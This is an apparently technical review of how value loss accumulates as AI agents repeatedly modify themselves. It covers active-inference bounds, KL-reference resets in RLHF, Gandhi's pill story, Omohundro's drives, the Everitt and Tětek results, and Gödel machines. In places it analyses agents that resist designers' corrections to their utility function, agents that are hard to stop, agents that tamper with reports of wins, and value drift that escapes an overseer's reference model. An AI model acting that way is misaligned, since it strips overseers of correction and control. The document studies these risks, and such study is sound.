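$$C\delta^2\sum_{t=1}^{T}t^2=C\delta^2\,\frac{T(T+1)(2T+1)}{6}\approx\frac{C}{3}\,\delta^2T^3$$

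The cost of a single time step grows as the square of t, and adding up the time steps raises the power to three.

In an uncorrelated random walk, each step goes in a random direction, independent of the earlier steps. The squared distance after t steps is the sum of the squared step lengths, plus terms that depend on the angles between different steps. Those terms average to zero, which leaves an average squared distance of tδ². Summing C times this average over T steps gives an average total of Cδ²T(T + 1)/2, which grows as T².

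If the chain stays within distance R of the original, each time step adds at most CR² to the loss, so the total over T steps is at most CR²T. This covers cyclic chains and chains that move away once and then stay put.

The table compares four chains with steps of length 0.1 and a loss of half the squared distance per time step. The last column extends each chain in the same way for another ten steps.

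| Chain | Path length, ten steps | Final distance, ten steps | Cost of ten steps (nats) | Cost of twenty steps (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One way, in a straight line | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.925 | 14.35 |
| Five steps out, five back | 1.0 | 0 | 0.425 | 0.85 |
| Random walk | 1.0 | about 0.32 | 0.275 on average | 1.05 on average |
| One step out, one back, repeated | 1.0 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

The agent loses 77 times as much over the one-way chain as over the alternating one, even though both have a path length of 1.0. Under Theorem 2, the loss from uncertainty depends on the distance from the original at each moment, although Buteau writes that path length determines it.

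Every loop adds to the loss even though it ends where it began, because the agent differs from the original in the meantime. Returning to the original stops further loss but doesn't recover what was already lost. The zeros in the table assume that the return restores the original exactly.

The theorem gives only a minimum loss, so it can't show that the loss over a loop is small. In the second chain, the original agent has to foresee that its fifth successor will turn back. If it is unsure of that, it is also unsure what it will be at step ten, even if the chain does end at distance zero.

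### Time away from the original

The total loss depends on how far the agent moves and how long it stays changed. With the same loss per time step, an agent that jumps a distance of 1.0 at the first of ten time steps and stays there loses 5 nats in total. If it makes the same jump at the tenth time step, it loses only 0.5 nats, about a quarter of what it would lose by getting there gradually. Buteau concludes that an active inference agent favours incremental improvement, but an agent that plans ten time steps ahead would lose less by jumping late, though it would also give up any benefit of having changed earlier.

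Adding up time steps can also count the same uncertainty many times. Take the robot from the previous section, whose cleaned lamp will be either 0.85 or 0.95 reliable in the charged state. Its uncertainty about which value is correct adds 0.014 nats to the total per time step, or 1.4 nats over a hundred time steps. Yet the robot is missing only the answer to one yes-or-no question with equal odds, which is 0.69 nats of information however long it watches the lamp. Expected free energy scores each time step separately, so the repetition is part of the method, but it means the total doesn't measure how much the agent doesn't know.

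The cubic growth can't continue forever either. With two lamp colours, mutual information can't exceed 0.69 nats per time step. If each step is 0.1, half the squared distance passes that limit at the twelfth step. After that, the total can grow at most in proportion to time.

For larger distances, Buteau replaces the squared distance with a formula that allows for the curvature κ of the space of distributions:

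$$\frac{1}{2\kappa}\sin^2\!\big(\sqrt{\kappa}\,d\big)$$

This limit is weaker, not stronger as Buteau describes it, because the sine of a positive number is always smaller than the number itself. With Buteau's curvature of κ = 4, the formula peaks at 0.125 nats at a distance of 0.79 and falls back to zero at 1.57. *The analytic dually flat space of the mixture family* gives the correct curvature, κ = 1/4, with which the formula keeps rising up to the maximum distance of π. For the one-way chain in the table, the total is 0.79 nats with Buteau's curvature and 1.82 with the correct one.

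### Tests on four kinds of chain

Buteau tested four types of chain, each up to ten steps long, on random agents with 3, 5, 8 or 12 hidden states, using 25 random seeds for each combination of chain type and agent size. The first type followed the shortest path in Fisher-Rao distance, and the second followed a straight line in the probabilities themselves. The third was an uncorrelated random walk. The fourth was a correlated random walk, in which each step mixed a random direction with a drift direction at a correlation of 0.5. Buteau reports how the total loss grew for three of the four types.

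| Chain | Fitted exponent of total cost | Buteau's long-run prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 2.62 | 3 |
| Correlated random walk | 2.02 | 2.5 |
| Uncorrelated random walk | 1.75 | 2 |

Buteau attributes the shortfalls to the chains being short, and arithmetic supports this for two of them. The running totals of the square numbers are 1, 5, 14 and so on, and a power law fitted to the first ten totals has an exponent of 2.61. The same fit to the running totals of 1, 2, 3 and so on gives 1.75. The tests therefore match the growth laws almost perfectly, but this was almost guaranteed once the loss at each time step was close to half the squared distance.

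The long-run prediction for the correlated walk is doubtful. In the tests, distance grew as the number of steps to the power of 0.73, which gives an exponent of about 2.5 for the total, but this holds only for short chains. If the drift direction is fixed at the start, as Buteau's notation suggests, the drift eventually outweighs the random part and the exponent approaches 3. If the drift instead follows the direction of the previous step, the chain's direction gradually stops depending on its original one and the exponent approaches 2.

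Buteau says that the tests confirm all cases, including chains that loop or turn back. But none of the four types of chain in the tests is designed to return to the original agent, so only the formula supports the claim that cyclic chains lose little.

Risk, which covers the changes that Theorem 2 leaves out, also accumulated. In a separate test with 12 seeds, Buteau repeatedly changed one part of the agent, and total foreseen risk grew as the number of steps raised to a power of 1.7 to 1.8. That exponent is about what ten steps would give if risk rose in proportion to distance rather than to its square.

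### An agent that seeks capability

Buteau also tested an agent that chooses changes to increase its empowerment, a measure of how much its actions determine what it will observe. At each of ten steps, the program drew 80 random changes of length 0.05 and kept the one that increased empowerment the most.

The agent mainly changed its dynamics. With eight hidden states, its dynamics changed by 0.87 times the total distance and its perception by 0.46 times. These shares add up to more than 1 because the parts combine as squares. The foreseen ambiguity stayed between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁷ nats, while the foreseen risk rose from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴.

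Buteau concludes that an agent can avoid the ambiguity this way but still faces the risk, which would hold back an active inference agent. The figures are too small to support the claim about risk, since even the highest risk is a tenth of the noise Buteau reports for the setup.

The ambiguity figures are also surprisingly low. If a step of 0.05 changes perception by 0.46 times its length, half the square of that change, averaged over eight equally likely states, is about 0.00003 nats, some 300 times the highest ambiguity Buteau reports. Either the constant C is tiny for these agents, in which case the ambiguity penalty would hardly deter them from modifying themselves, or the program computed ambiguity differently in this test.

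### What the tests measured

In the tests of chains, Buteau's main measure of loss was the KL divergence between the original perception and the successor's, rather than mutual information. This is the error the agent would make if it assumed that its successor would perceive exactly as it does now. The divergence grew as distance raised to a power between 2.01 and 2.08 for all four types of chain.

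The exponent must be close to 2 whether or not the theorem is true, because KL divergence is close to half the squared Fisher-Rao distance for small changes. The loss at each time step must also be almost independent of the route, because the calculation uses only the first and latest perceptions.

Error also differs from uncertainty. Suppose the robot is certain that its lamp will stay 0.9 reliable, but the lamp turns out to be 0.95 reliable. The KL divergence is 0.021 nats, but the mutual information is zero because the robot considered only one successor possible. Expected free energy therefore contains no penalty, even though the robot was wrong about its successor.

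Mutual information grew as distance to the power of roughly 4.5, so it falls below a quadratic limit at small distances, as the previous section explained. At a tenth of the distance where the two curves cross, mutual information is only about 1/300 of the limit.

The steep curve also shows how the agent's uncertainty grew. *Search for optimal measure for discriminating spike trains with different randomness*, a study of how to tell nerve signals apart, gives a formula for a parameter with two equally likely values that lie close together. The mutual information is one eighth of the Fisher information times the squared difference between the values. Fisher information measures how sharply observations respond to the parameter. For the lamp whose reliability may be 0.85 or 0.95, the formula gives the 0.014 nats found earlier. *Certain Relations between Mutual Information and Fidelity of Statistical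 Estimation* (2010) derives a similar relation for any narrow spread of values.

Mutual information depends on the square of the spread in the agent's beliefs about its successor. If mutual information grows as distance to the power of 4.5, the spread grows as distance to the power of about 2.25. The theorem's proof assumes that the spread is at least proportional to distance, but these measurements contradict that assumption at small distances.

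Under the steeper curve, the agent would lose even less in a loop, and could wander near the original with almost no loss. Suppose the loss per time step is 0.5 × d^4.5, where d is the distance. This matches the earlier loss at a distance of 1.0. The total loss over the one-way chain of ten steps then falls from 1.925 nats to 1.18. It falls from 0.425 to 0.043 for the loop of five steps out and five back, and from 0.025 to 0.00008 for the alternating chain.

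### When each successor judges the next change

In Theorem 2, the original agent calculates the loss over the whole chain, but it makes only the first change. Buteau's agent calculates the loss from each change under its current model, which is m1 after the first change. Unless something makes the agent keep measuring from m0, it will use m1's perception as the starting point for the second change, and the perception of each later model for the change that follows.

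With this moving reference, small steps are nearly free. If the agent covers a distance D in N equal steps, each step has length D/N, and the total is

$$N\cdot\frac12\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^2=\frac{D^2}{2N}$$

The total loss over a distance of 1.0 is 0.05 nats in ten steps, 0.005 in a hundred and 0.0005 in a thousand. If each successor counts its uncertainty over ten time steps instead of one, the losses are ten times larger but still shrink towards zero as the chain is divided into more steps. From the original agent's point of view, the total loss over the same distance grows with the number of steps, from 1.925 nats in ten steps to 16.9 in a hundred.

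The moving reference also removes the difference in loss between one-way and cyclic chains. All four chains in the first table would have a total loss of 0.05 nats, because each has ten steps of 0.1. The alternating chain, which never gets further than 0.1 from the original, would lose as much as the one that ends ten times as far away.

Physicists have studied the same sum. When an experimenter abruptly changes the energy levels of a system in contact with a heat bath and lets it settle, the system wastes work in proportion to the KL divergence between its old and new distributions. Ansbacher, Hartle and colleagues (2026), in *Finite relaxation protocols with minimal dissipation*, looked for the sequence of N intermediate stages that wastes the least work. For large N, the minimum is the squared Fisher-Rao distance between the starting and final distributions divided by 2N, in units of temperature.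 The best sequence runs close to, but not exactly along, the shortest path between them. The paper also cites an earlier result that adding one more stage can always reduce the loss.

*Measuring thermodynamic length* (Crooks, 2007) shows that the loss on a given path is lowest when the steps are equally long, and that it shrinks as the steps get finer, even on a round trip. A self-modifying agent with a moving reference can therefore make the loss from any change acceptably small by splitting the change into enough steps. An agent that preferred plans with low loss would have an incentive to do so.

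### Moving references in practice

Developers of language models face a version of this choice in reinforcement learning, where they often penalize the model for moving away from a reference model, measured by KL divergence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a fixed reference as the most common choice, usually the model from before this stage of training, although developers can also use a later checkpoint.

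A fixed reference can hold training back. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that the penalty may dominate during long training runs, and the model then hardly changes. It therefore replaces the reference from time to time with a recent copy of the model. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same at regular intervals while training a model to give shorter answers, so that the model changes gradually rather than in one large jump.

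*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states how much restraint is left after such resets. If training reaches its optimum before each one, the best policy in round i is the same as with a fixed reference and a penalty i times weaker. This is because, under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each action by an exponential factor in its reward r:

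$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

Each reset multiplies the odds of one action over another by the same factor. Suppose a model is equally likely to take either of two actions at first, one action's reward is one unit higher, and β is 1. The model chooses the better-rewarded action 73% of the time after the first round, 88% after the second and 99.3% after the fifth. The penalty stays at full strength within each round, but it barely limits the total change over many rounds.

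That can help if the reward is right. The same paper compared resets with a fixed reference whose penalty was divided by i in round i. The weakening penalty did better than a constant one, but resets did better than both. The paper attributes this to each new reference keeping the model close to a good region found in the round before. In all these cases the developers decide when to move the reference, whereas a self-modifying agent would move it by changing.

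### How the original could bind its successors

Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* uses a story about Gandhi to illustrate the problem. Someone offers him a million dollars for each pill he takes that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. He is willing to take five, since he trusts a 95% pacifist to remain peaceful. But after five pills he is that 95% pacifist, who cares a little less about nonviolence and is willing to take five more. If every version of him reasons this way, he ends up a murderer.

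*Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* (2018) applies the story to an AI that can adjust how strictly it follows some constraint. The original AI accepts a reduction to 95% of its strictness and no further. Its successor applies the same rule, which permits a reduction to 90.25% of the original level. At that rate, strictness falls below half the original level after 14 changes.

Active inference agents could slide in the same way. Suppose each change of 0.1 in the same direction brings a benefit of 0.01 nats in every later time step, and an agent subtracts half the squared distance from its own position for uncertainty. The original agent calculates a net gain of 0.005 nats per time step from one change, nothing from two and a loss from three or more, so it would like to stop after one. But its successor measures distance from its own position, so it also expects a gain of 0.005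 from one more change. If ten models in a row each make a change, one per time step, the original agent would count a total loss of 1.375 nats over the ten time steps, compared with a gain of 0.05 if the changes had stopped after the first.

An original agent that foresees this can refuse the first change. It then needs no control over its successors, because the chain can't start without that change. But it also gives up the 0.05 nats and has to predict how later models will choose. Buteau's theory depends on the claim that such predictions take substantial resources.

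To keep the gain, the original agent has to make sure that its successors keep its limit. In Alexander's story, Gandhi could swear an oath to stop after five pills. The equivalent for Buteau's agent would be a preference for staying within 0.1 of m0 that every successor inherits. The agent has no such preference as the theory stands, and a designer who added one would also have to make sure that no successor weakens it. Alexander notes that Gandhi, once he is a 95% pacifist, will be tempted to swear his own oath at 90%.

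Gandhi could instead leave what he values most with a friend, who would destroy it all if he took a sixth pill. For similar protection, a self-modifying agent would need an overseer who keeps a copy of m0 and the procedure for comparing models out of the agent's reach, and who refuses to run any model that has moved too far from m0. This would restore the fixed reference that Theorem 2 needs, but it would be an external constraint, and Buteau presents the preservation of alignment as a property of the agent's architecture that needs no such constraint.

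In the comments on *Schelling Shifts*, one reader objects that almost any AI would want to prevent its values from drifting, so humans need not solve the problem in advance. The author replies that an AI of roughly human ability could still wrongly believe that a small adjustment is safe. Another reader doubts that all drift is bad, since an agent may change one value to make it consistent with its others, and the original value may have been the mistake. An overseer who measured all drift from m0 would eventually block such corrections too.

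## Goal-directed agents that can rewrite their own policy

Buteau's agent holds back from changing itself because it can't be sure what it will become. An agent that pursues a goal has another reason for caution, because a successor with a different goal would stop working towards the present one. Such an agent judges each successor by how well it will serve the present goal, not by how far it has moved from the original model. The loss over a chain of modifications is therefore the value given up by the original agent's standards.

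An agent that reasons perfectly loses nothing by rewriting itself, however often it does so. If its reasoning is slightly imperfect, the loss can start small and grow exponentially until it reaches the maximum possible.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions, the numerical scores by which they rank outcomes. In a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he explained that self-modification is unusually sensitive because it affects everything the system does afterwards. A faster algorithm helps for the rest of the system's existence, but a subtle change of goals does harm for just as long, judged by the goals the system had before the change. For example, if an arsonist persuaded a book-loving agent to adopt the goal of burning books, the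 agent would spend its future destroying what it had valued.

Omohundro also argued that a system that can predict its own future will realize that later versions will want to modify themselves too. Those versions can keep serving its present goals only if it makes the goals explicit, so it has a reason to work out what they are and write them down. It would also resist even an additional goal. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later restatement of the argument, describes a chess robot that resists learning to value checkers because it would then play less chess.

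Omohundro allowed three exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, so that changing it is the best way to satisfy it. Storing the function might take up so much memory that the system deletes parts it never expects to use. A system might also add a desire for revenge to its goals and show this to its rivals to deter attacks. The later paper adds bargains made under pressure. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated one might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction.

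In all these cases, the system still judges the change by the goals it has at the time. The argument assumes this and also that the system foresees how the change will affect its later behaviour, but neither is guaranteed.

### A model with unlimited freedom to change

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, built a formal model to find out when Omohundro's argument holds. At each time step, the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which is information from the environment. A history is the record of actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that picks the next action for every history. Each time step has a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent adds these up after discounting later ones by a factor γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a utility of 1 counts as 0.9 one step ahead and as about 0.1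 after 22 steps, and the most the agent can collect in total is 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

Everitt and colleagues model self-modification by splitting every action into two parts. One part affects the world, and the other selects the policy that will choose the next action. In a second version of the model, the agent selects its next utility function instead, and the policy follows from that. They deliberately overestimate what a real system could do by letting the agent make any available change at any time.

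Learning doesn't count as self-modification here, because a single policy can prescribe different actions after different histories. A program that plays better chess after a thousand games may still be following the policy it started with.

The model also assumes that utility depends only on what happens in the world, not on whether the agent has modified itself. The agent therefore has no inherent preference against self-modification. A designer could add one, but Everitt and colleagues point out that it would also discourage useful changes, such as rewriting the code to run faster.

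### Three ways to value a modification

Whether the agent uses its freedom safely depends on how it calculates the value of an action. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent judges the future with its current utility function, but assumes that its current policy will go on choosing its actions.
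- A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts its actions from the policy it will actually have.

Their example is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. It can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the program earns an average of 0.6 per step by playing well. After the change, it would have no reason to play well and would earn 0.1 per step under its original utility function, starting with the next move.

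| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change because it expects to be perfectly satisfied afterwards. Everitt and colleagues prove that no policy can do better by the agent's own calculation. In the worst case, the agent would then care only about surviving to enjoy its new utility function, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change and may damage itself by accident, so only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse.

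The refusal applies only to changes to the agent itself. The agent might still tamper with the chessboard software to make it report wins that never happened, because these reports would satisfy its unchanged utility function.

### When the freedom is harmless

The main theorem concerns a realistic agent whose first policy, π₁, is optimal. Let hₜ be the history at step t, πₜ the policy in force by then, and Q₁ the value of an action by the original utility function. Then

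$$Q_1\big(h_t\,\pi_t(h_t)\big)=Q_1\big(h_t\,\pi_1(h_t)\big)$$

At every step, the current policy's choice has the same value as the choice the original policy would have made, so the loss is zero after any number of self-modifications.

The proof is by induction on the sequence of policies. Suppose the current policy chooses optimally by the original standard but installs a successor that would choose worse after even one possible percept. The agent gives every percept a nonzero probability, so this successor has a lower expected value than the original policy. Installing it was therefore not optimal, which contradicts the assumption. So each successor must also be optimal, and no error accumulates.

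Hibbard (2011) had already proved a related proposition in *Model-based Utility Functions*. He assumed that the agent discounts at a constant rate, that the environment can't read or alter its program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Under these assumptions, the agent never changes its policy. A strictly better policy would have to do better after some observation, but the optimal policy already picks the best available option after every observation.

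Everitt and colleagues object that Hibbard's result depends in large part on the requirement of strict improvement. An ignorant agent is indifferent between changing and staying the same, so under Hibbard's rule for ties it would also stay the same. Their own theorem finds no harm for realistic agents, however they break ties.

Hibbard argues that his result still allows an agent to improve its picture of the world. He says an agent can't use its present predictions to judge whether a different way of predicting would be more accurate, so it has to compare both with what has already happened. His model treats that comparison as ordinary learning.

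An agent's behaviour can change completely even when it loses no value. If two openings win equally often, the chess program can switch from always playing one to always playing the other. The total variation distance between its old and new policies is then 1, the maximum, although it has lost nothing by its own standard. The theorem covers only the histories that the agent's own choices lead to. A later policy may play terribly in positions that arise only from a blunder the agent would never make, which could matter if someone else made a move on its behalf.

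The original utility function has to be right as well. Everitt and colleagues list several problems that could arise when a realistic agent preserves it. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned about human values, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also remove any part of its program that makes it explore, since exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

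### Four kinds of imperfection

Perfect optimization is out of reach in any complicated environment. When Hibbard restated his proposition in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he added the assumption that the agent has enough resources to calculate all the values exactly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens without such assumptions. They kept the model of Everitt and colleagues and introduced four kinds of imperfect agent:

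- An ε-optimizer makes choices whose total expected value is up to ε below the best possible.
- An ε-misaligned agent has a utility function that is wrong by up to ε per time step.
- An ε-ignorant agent has beliefs about the next percept that are up to ε from the truth in total variation distance.
- An impatient agent uses a discount factor γ that is lower than the correct one, γ*.

The ε-optimizer knows everything it needs to know but makes poor use of it. The other three optimize perfectly with incorrect information.

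For each agent, Tětek and colleagues calculated the most value it could lose from step t onwards, compared with the best it could do from there. They start discounting at step t. The examples in the table use γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, so the maximum possible loss is 10.

| Agent | Largest loss from step t onwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ε-optimizer | the smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at first, up to 10 later |
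| ε-misaligned | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| ε-ignorant | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 |

For the impatient agent, let k be the smallest whole number of steps for which γ^k is 1/2 or less. The limit is then

$$\gamma_*^{\,k-1}\,\big[F(\gamma_*)-F(\gamma)\big],\qquad\text{where}\quad F(x)=\frac{1+x-x^{1-k}}{1-x}$$

If the agent uses a factor of 0.9 where 0.99 would be correct, the limit is 87 out of a possible 100. This is because a factor of 0.9 puts half of the total weight on the first six or seven steps, so the agent is indifferent between getting full utility only during those steps and getting full utility only after them. With the correct factor, those steps carry only about 6% of the weight.

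Impatience can therefore cause a large loss, but the loss doesn't grow as the chain of modifications gets longer. The same is true of misalignment and ignorance. Agents with these flaws choose optimally by their own standards, so the theorem of Everitt and colleagues applies to them, and they never install a successor they consider worse. Their information stays as wrong as it was at the start. Only the ε-optimizer's loss can grow exponentially.

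### How discounting enlarges a small error

An ε-optimizer accepts any plan whose value, seen from the first step, falls short of the best by no more than ε. Because of discounting, a loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1)δ at the first step. The agent can therefore accept the loss as long as

$$\gamma^{t-1}\delta\le\varepsilon,\qquad\text{or}\qquad\delta\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}$$

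With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the acceptable loss doubles about every six and a half steps. Steps are numbered from 1, so the exponent t − 1 is the number of steps since the start. The acceptable loss is 0.10 after 22 steps and 1.03 after 44. After 66 steps it reaches the maximum of 10, and the agent may then be getting no utility at all.

Large gains in precision add relatively few steps before the maximum loss is possible. If ε were a thousand times smaller, the agent could reach that loss after about 131 steps instead of 66. Each further thousandfold reduction adds about 66 steps.

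How far ahead the agent looks makes more difference. With γ = 0.99 and the same relative error, 0.1% of the maximum, the agent could lose everything after about 690 steps. An agent that looks ten times as far ahead takes about ten times as long to reach that point.

The first agent never loses more than ε by its own discounted standard, so from its point of view none of this is a serious failure. Its designers would have little to complain about if they really cared ten times less about what happens 22 steps later. Tětek and colleagues think designers are more likely to use discounting for convenience, for example because planning far ahead takes too much computation. Those designers would still care about the distant losses that the agent ignores.

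### What the worst case looks like

All four limits are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues show that each is at most a small constant factor above what some agent would lose. For the ε-optimizer, they describe an agent with two actions, worth 1 and 0. Its policies are numbered, and each installs the next. The agent takes the action worth 1 under the early policies and the action worth 0 under every policy after a certain number.

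With the figures above, the agent can take the good action for 66 steps and the bad one forever after. Discounted to the first step, its total loss is 0.0096, just within the tolerance of 0.01. After 22 steps the same failure is worth 0.097, and after 44 steps 0.98. The agent's actions stay perfect for all 66 steps, so the loss grows exponentially only because the failure is getting closer.

A fixed policy could behave the same way by taking the good action for 66 steps and then switching. Everitt and colleagues prove that every self-modifying policy in their model has a fixed counterpart with the same outward actions and value. Tětek and colleagues conclude that an ε-optimizer that can't modify itself keeps its loss within ε. This is true if the agent comes within ε of the best possible value in every situation it meets, which is how they first describe such an agent. But their theorem requires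 this only at the first step, and under that weaker requirement a fixed policy is no safer than a self-modifying one.

Self-modification changes how reasonable the stronger assumption is. An agent that keeps its planning program makes a new decision at every step, with about the same accuracy each time. A distant disaster that it ignored at the start will come within its horizon, and it can still change course. An agent that has replaced its planner may no longer be able to detect the disaster.

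The growing limit also applies only on average, so an unlikely event can cause a large loss early. Suppose the first percept takes an unusual value once in a thousand cases. An ε-optimizer could install a successor that works perfectly except after that percept, when it gives up all future utility. The agent then loses 9 of a possible 10 units of utility after a single step, but this adds only 0.009 to the expected loss. Tětek and colleagues use this example to show why their theorem needs an average, although they mistakenly assign the loss to the common percept.

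If errors are random instead of as harmful as possible, an agent with errors in its utility function can still lose a quarter of the worst-case amount, and one with errors in its beliefs can lose a sixteenth. The analysis of random errors does not cover the ε-optimizer, whose loss is the only one that grows, so the results do not show whether a typical ε-optimizer would deteriorate quickly, slowly or not at all.

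### Going back to the first policy

Tětek and colleagues also prove that if the original policy is within ε of the best in the situation the agent has reached, switching back to it lowers the expected value by at most ε. Switching back may instead raise the value by much more than ε.

In the worst-case chain, restoring the first policy restarts the countdown, so an overseer who restored it every 60 steps would see the good action every time. More generally, each restoration resets the limit to ε, as long as the first policy still suits the situation. Restoring it every 22 steps would keep the limit at or below 0.10, while on a one-way chain the limit rises to 10. This is an advantage of cyclic chains, and the overseer can use it without knowing whether the agent has deteriorated.

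The agent can't be relied on to make the return itself, because at the start it regards the total future loss as too small to matter, and its later policies may have gone wrong.

### When each self approves the next step

The ε-optimizer runs into problems even though its goals don't change. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Gandhi's goals do change, much like those of the system that takes a marketer's money. He is paid to take a series of pills, each of which reduces his reluctance to murder. At each stage he is willing to take the next few pills, but the original Gandhi would never have agreed to become the killer he ends up as.

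Gandhi's plan to stop after five pills is ignorant reasoning in Everitt and colleagues' sense. He judges the future by his present values, but he also assumes that his present self will decide about the sixth pill. A realistic Gandhi would predict that the 95% pacifist will decide, so he would count all the later pills against the first one and refuse it. Alexander finds this odd too, since Gandhi would be turning down a million dollars to avoid becoming someone who might act almost exactly as he does now.

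Gandhi has a strong reason to commit himself to a stopping point, because the end of the chain horrifies him. The ε-optimizer has almost no reason to do so, because it already has a rough estimate of how much its plan will lose by its own discounted standard, and a commitment could reduce that loss by at most ε.

Alexander proposes that Gandhi choose a Schelling point, an arbitrary point that takes on special value as a dividing line. To explain how such a line can hold, he gives the example of someone playing a computer game who has work the next day and plans to stop at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes seem harmless. They seem just as harmless at ten past, and the player keeps going until sunrise.

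The cause is hyperbolic discounting, which weights the next few minutes heavily and all later times about equally. Suppose an extra round at midnight gives 1 unit of pleasure but causes 3 units of misery at nine the next morning, and the player divides each by one plus the number of hours until it arrives. At eight in the evening, the pleasure counts as 0.20 and the misery as 0.21, so the player decides to stop at midnight. At midnight, the pleasure counts as 1 and the misery as 0.3, so the player carries on. The passage of time changes the player's preferences without any pill.

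The agents that Tětek and colleagues study can't slide in this way, because they discount by the same factor at every step. A later self therefore weighs two future events against each other exactly as an earlier self did.

The commitment raises the stakes of playing past midnight. If midnight is the only believable place to stop, continuing means playing all night, and the player still dislikes that enough to turn off the computer. Ten past twelve would be a weaker limit because nothing distinguishes it from twenty past. Alexander suggests that someone who is already late would do better to stop at the end of a turn.

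By the same reasoning, Gandhi's line would hold only if the 95% pacifist believes that a sixth pill would lead to many more, and still hates that prospect more than he wants another million dollars. He must also have no equally convincing place to stop further down. If 90% looks as good a line as 95%, he can take five more pills and tell himself he will stop there. Each pill also weakens the horror that keeps him from crossing the line, so he should commit himself early. Leaving his possessions with a friend replaces that horror with a penalty, but only if the later Gandhi still values them.

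All this assumes that the later self recognizes that it is sliding. *Value drift threat models*, an informal forum post, considers an AI that has many competing motives instead of a single utility function. One of them is concern for humans. The AI builds a successor, which builds another. Seeking power and building tools are useful in almost any environment, so those motives survive. But each successor has a somewhat different idea of what caring for humans means, and nothing outside the AI corrects it, so the concern for humans gradually disappears. The post offers no experiment or proof, but it describes a possibility that Alexander's story leaves out. The AI might notice that its values are changing and regard the change as correct moral reasoning, much as people today regard the rejection of slavery. It would then see no reason to respect a limit set by an earlier self that it considers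 less enlightened.

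## Agents that must prove each successor safe

An agent can guard against bad successors by changing itself only after proving, from stated axioms, that the change is safe or useful. If the axioms are true, no change introduces an error, however many changes the agent makes. But in the standard construction, each successor has to reason in a weaker formal system than its predecessor, so the agent can justify only a limited number of changes.

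### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher uses axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the program's initial code and a utility function, such as expected future reward. It looks for a rewrite and a proof of a "target theorem", which states that running the rewrite now yields more utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds both, the machine runs the rewrite, which may also replace the proof searcher.

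If the agent leaves its code as it is, it keeps searching, so a rewrite has to beat whatever the search might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that, if the axioms are consistent, every accepted rewrite is globally optimal in this sense. He adds that a proof of the target theorem also covers all later self-modifications that the present one affects.

The machine's axioms have to be true, not just consistent, at least in what they imply about rewrites. Suppose someone adds to the axioms of arithmetic the false statement that those axioms lead to a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the enlarged system is still consistent if arithmetic is, yet it proves a falsehood. A machine with axioms like these could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

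Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove, even with unlimited computing power. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that it misses infinitely many. The paper gives a program a score of 1 if it halts on a certain input and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. To confirm that an update raises the score, a prover has to show that the old program never outputs 1, and if that program runs forever, watching it run can't show this. A computer could list every update that a given proof system accepts, but not every true improvement. Adding finitely many missing improvements to the list would still leave it incomplete, so infinitely many must be missing.

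That limit applies to a single change as much as to a series.

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, study agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. Suppose an agent takes an action only if its formal system T proves that the action achieves a goal G. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't work out in advance what the successor will do. All it knows is that the successor will take an action b only after finding a proof in T that b leads to G. To approve the successor, it has to show for every possible action that such a proof could be relied on:

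$$\Box_T(b\to G)\;\to\;(b\to G)$$

□φ means "T proves φ". By Löb's theorem, if T proves □φ → φ for some statement φ, then T already proves φ.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem, which says that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Then T with the added axiom "φ is false" proves that T has no proof of φ. This is equivalent to proving that the enlarged system is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem the enlarged system is inconsistent. Because adding "φ is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

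An agent that could prove the formula for every action would therefore also prove that every action leads to G, including the ones it knows to be disastrous. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) makes the general point that a proof system can't prove that its own proof of a statement would be reliable unless it can already prove the statement. The agent can still check a particular proof line by line if the successor shows it one, but it would then have to approve every decision itself, with the successor only advising it.

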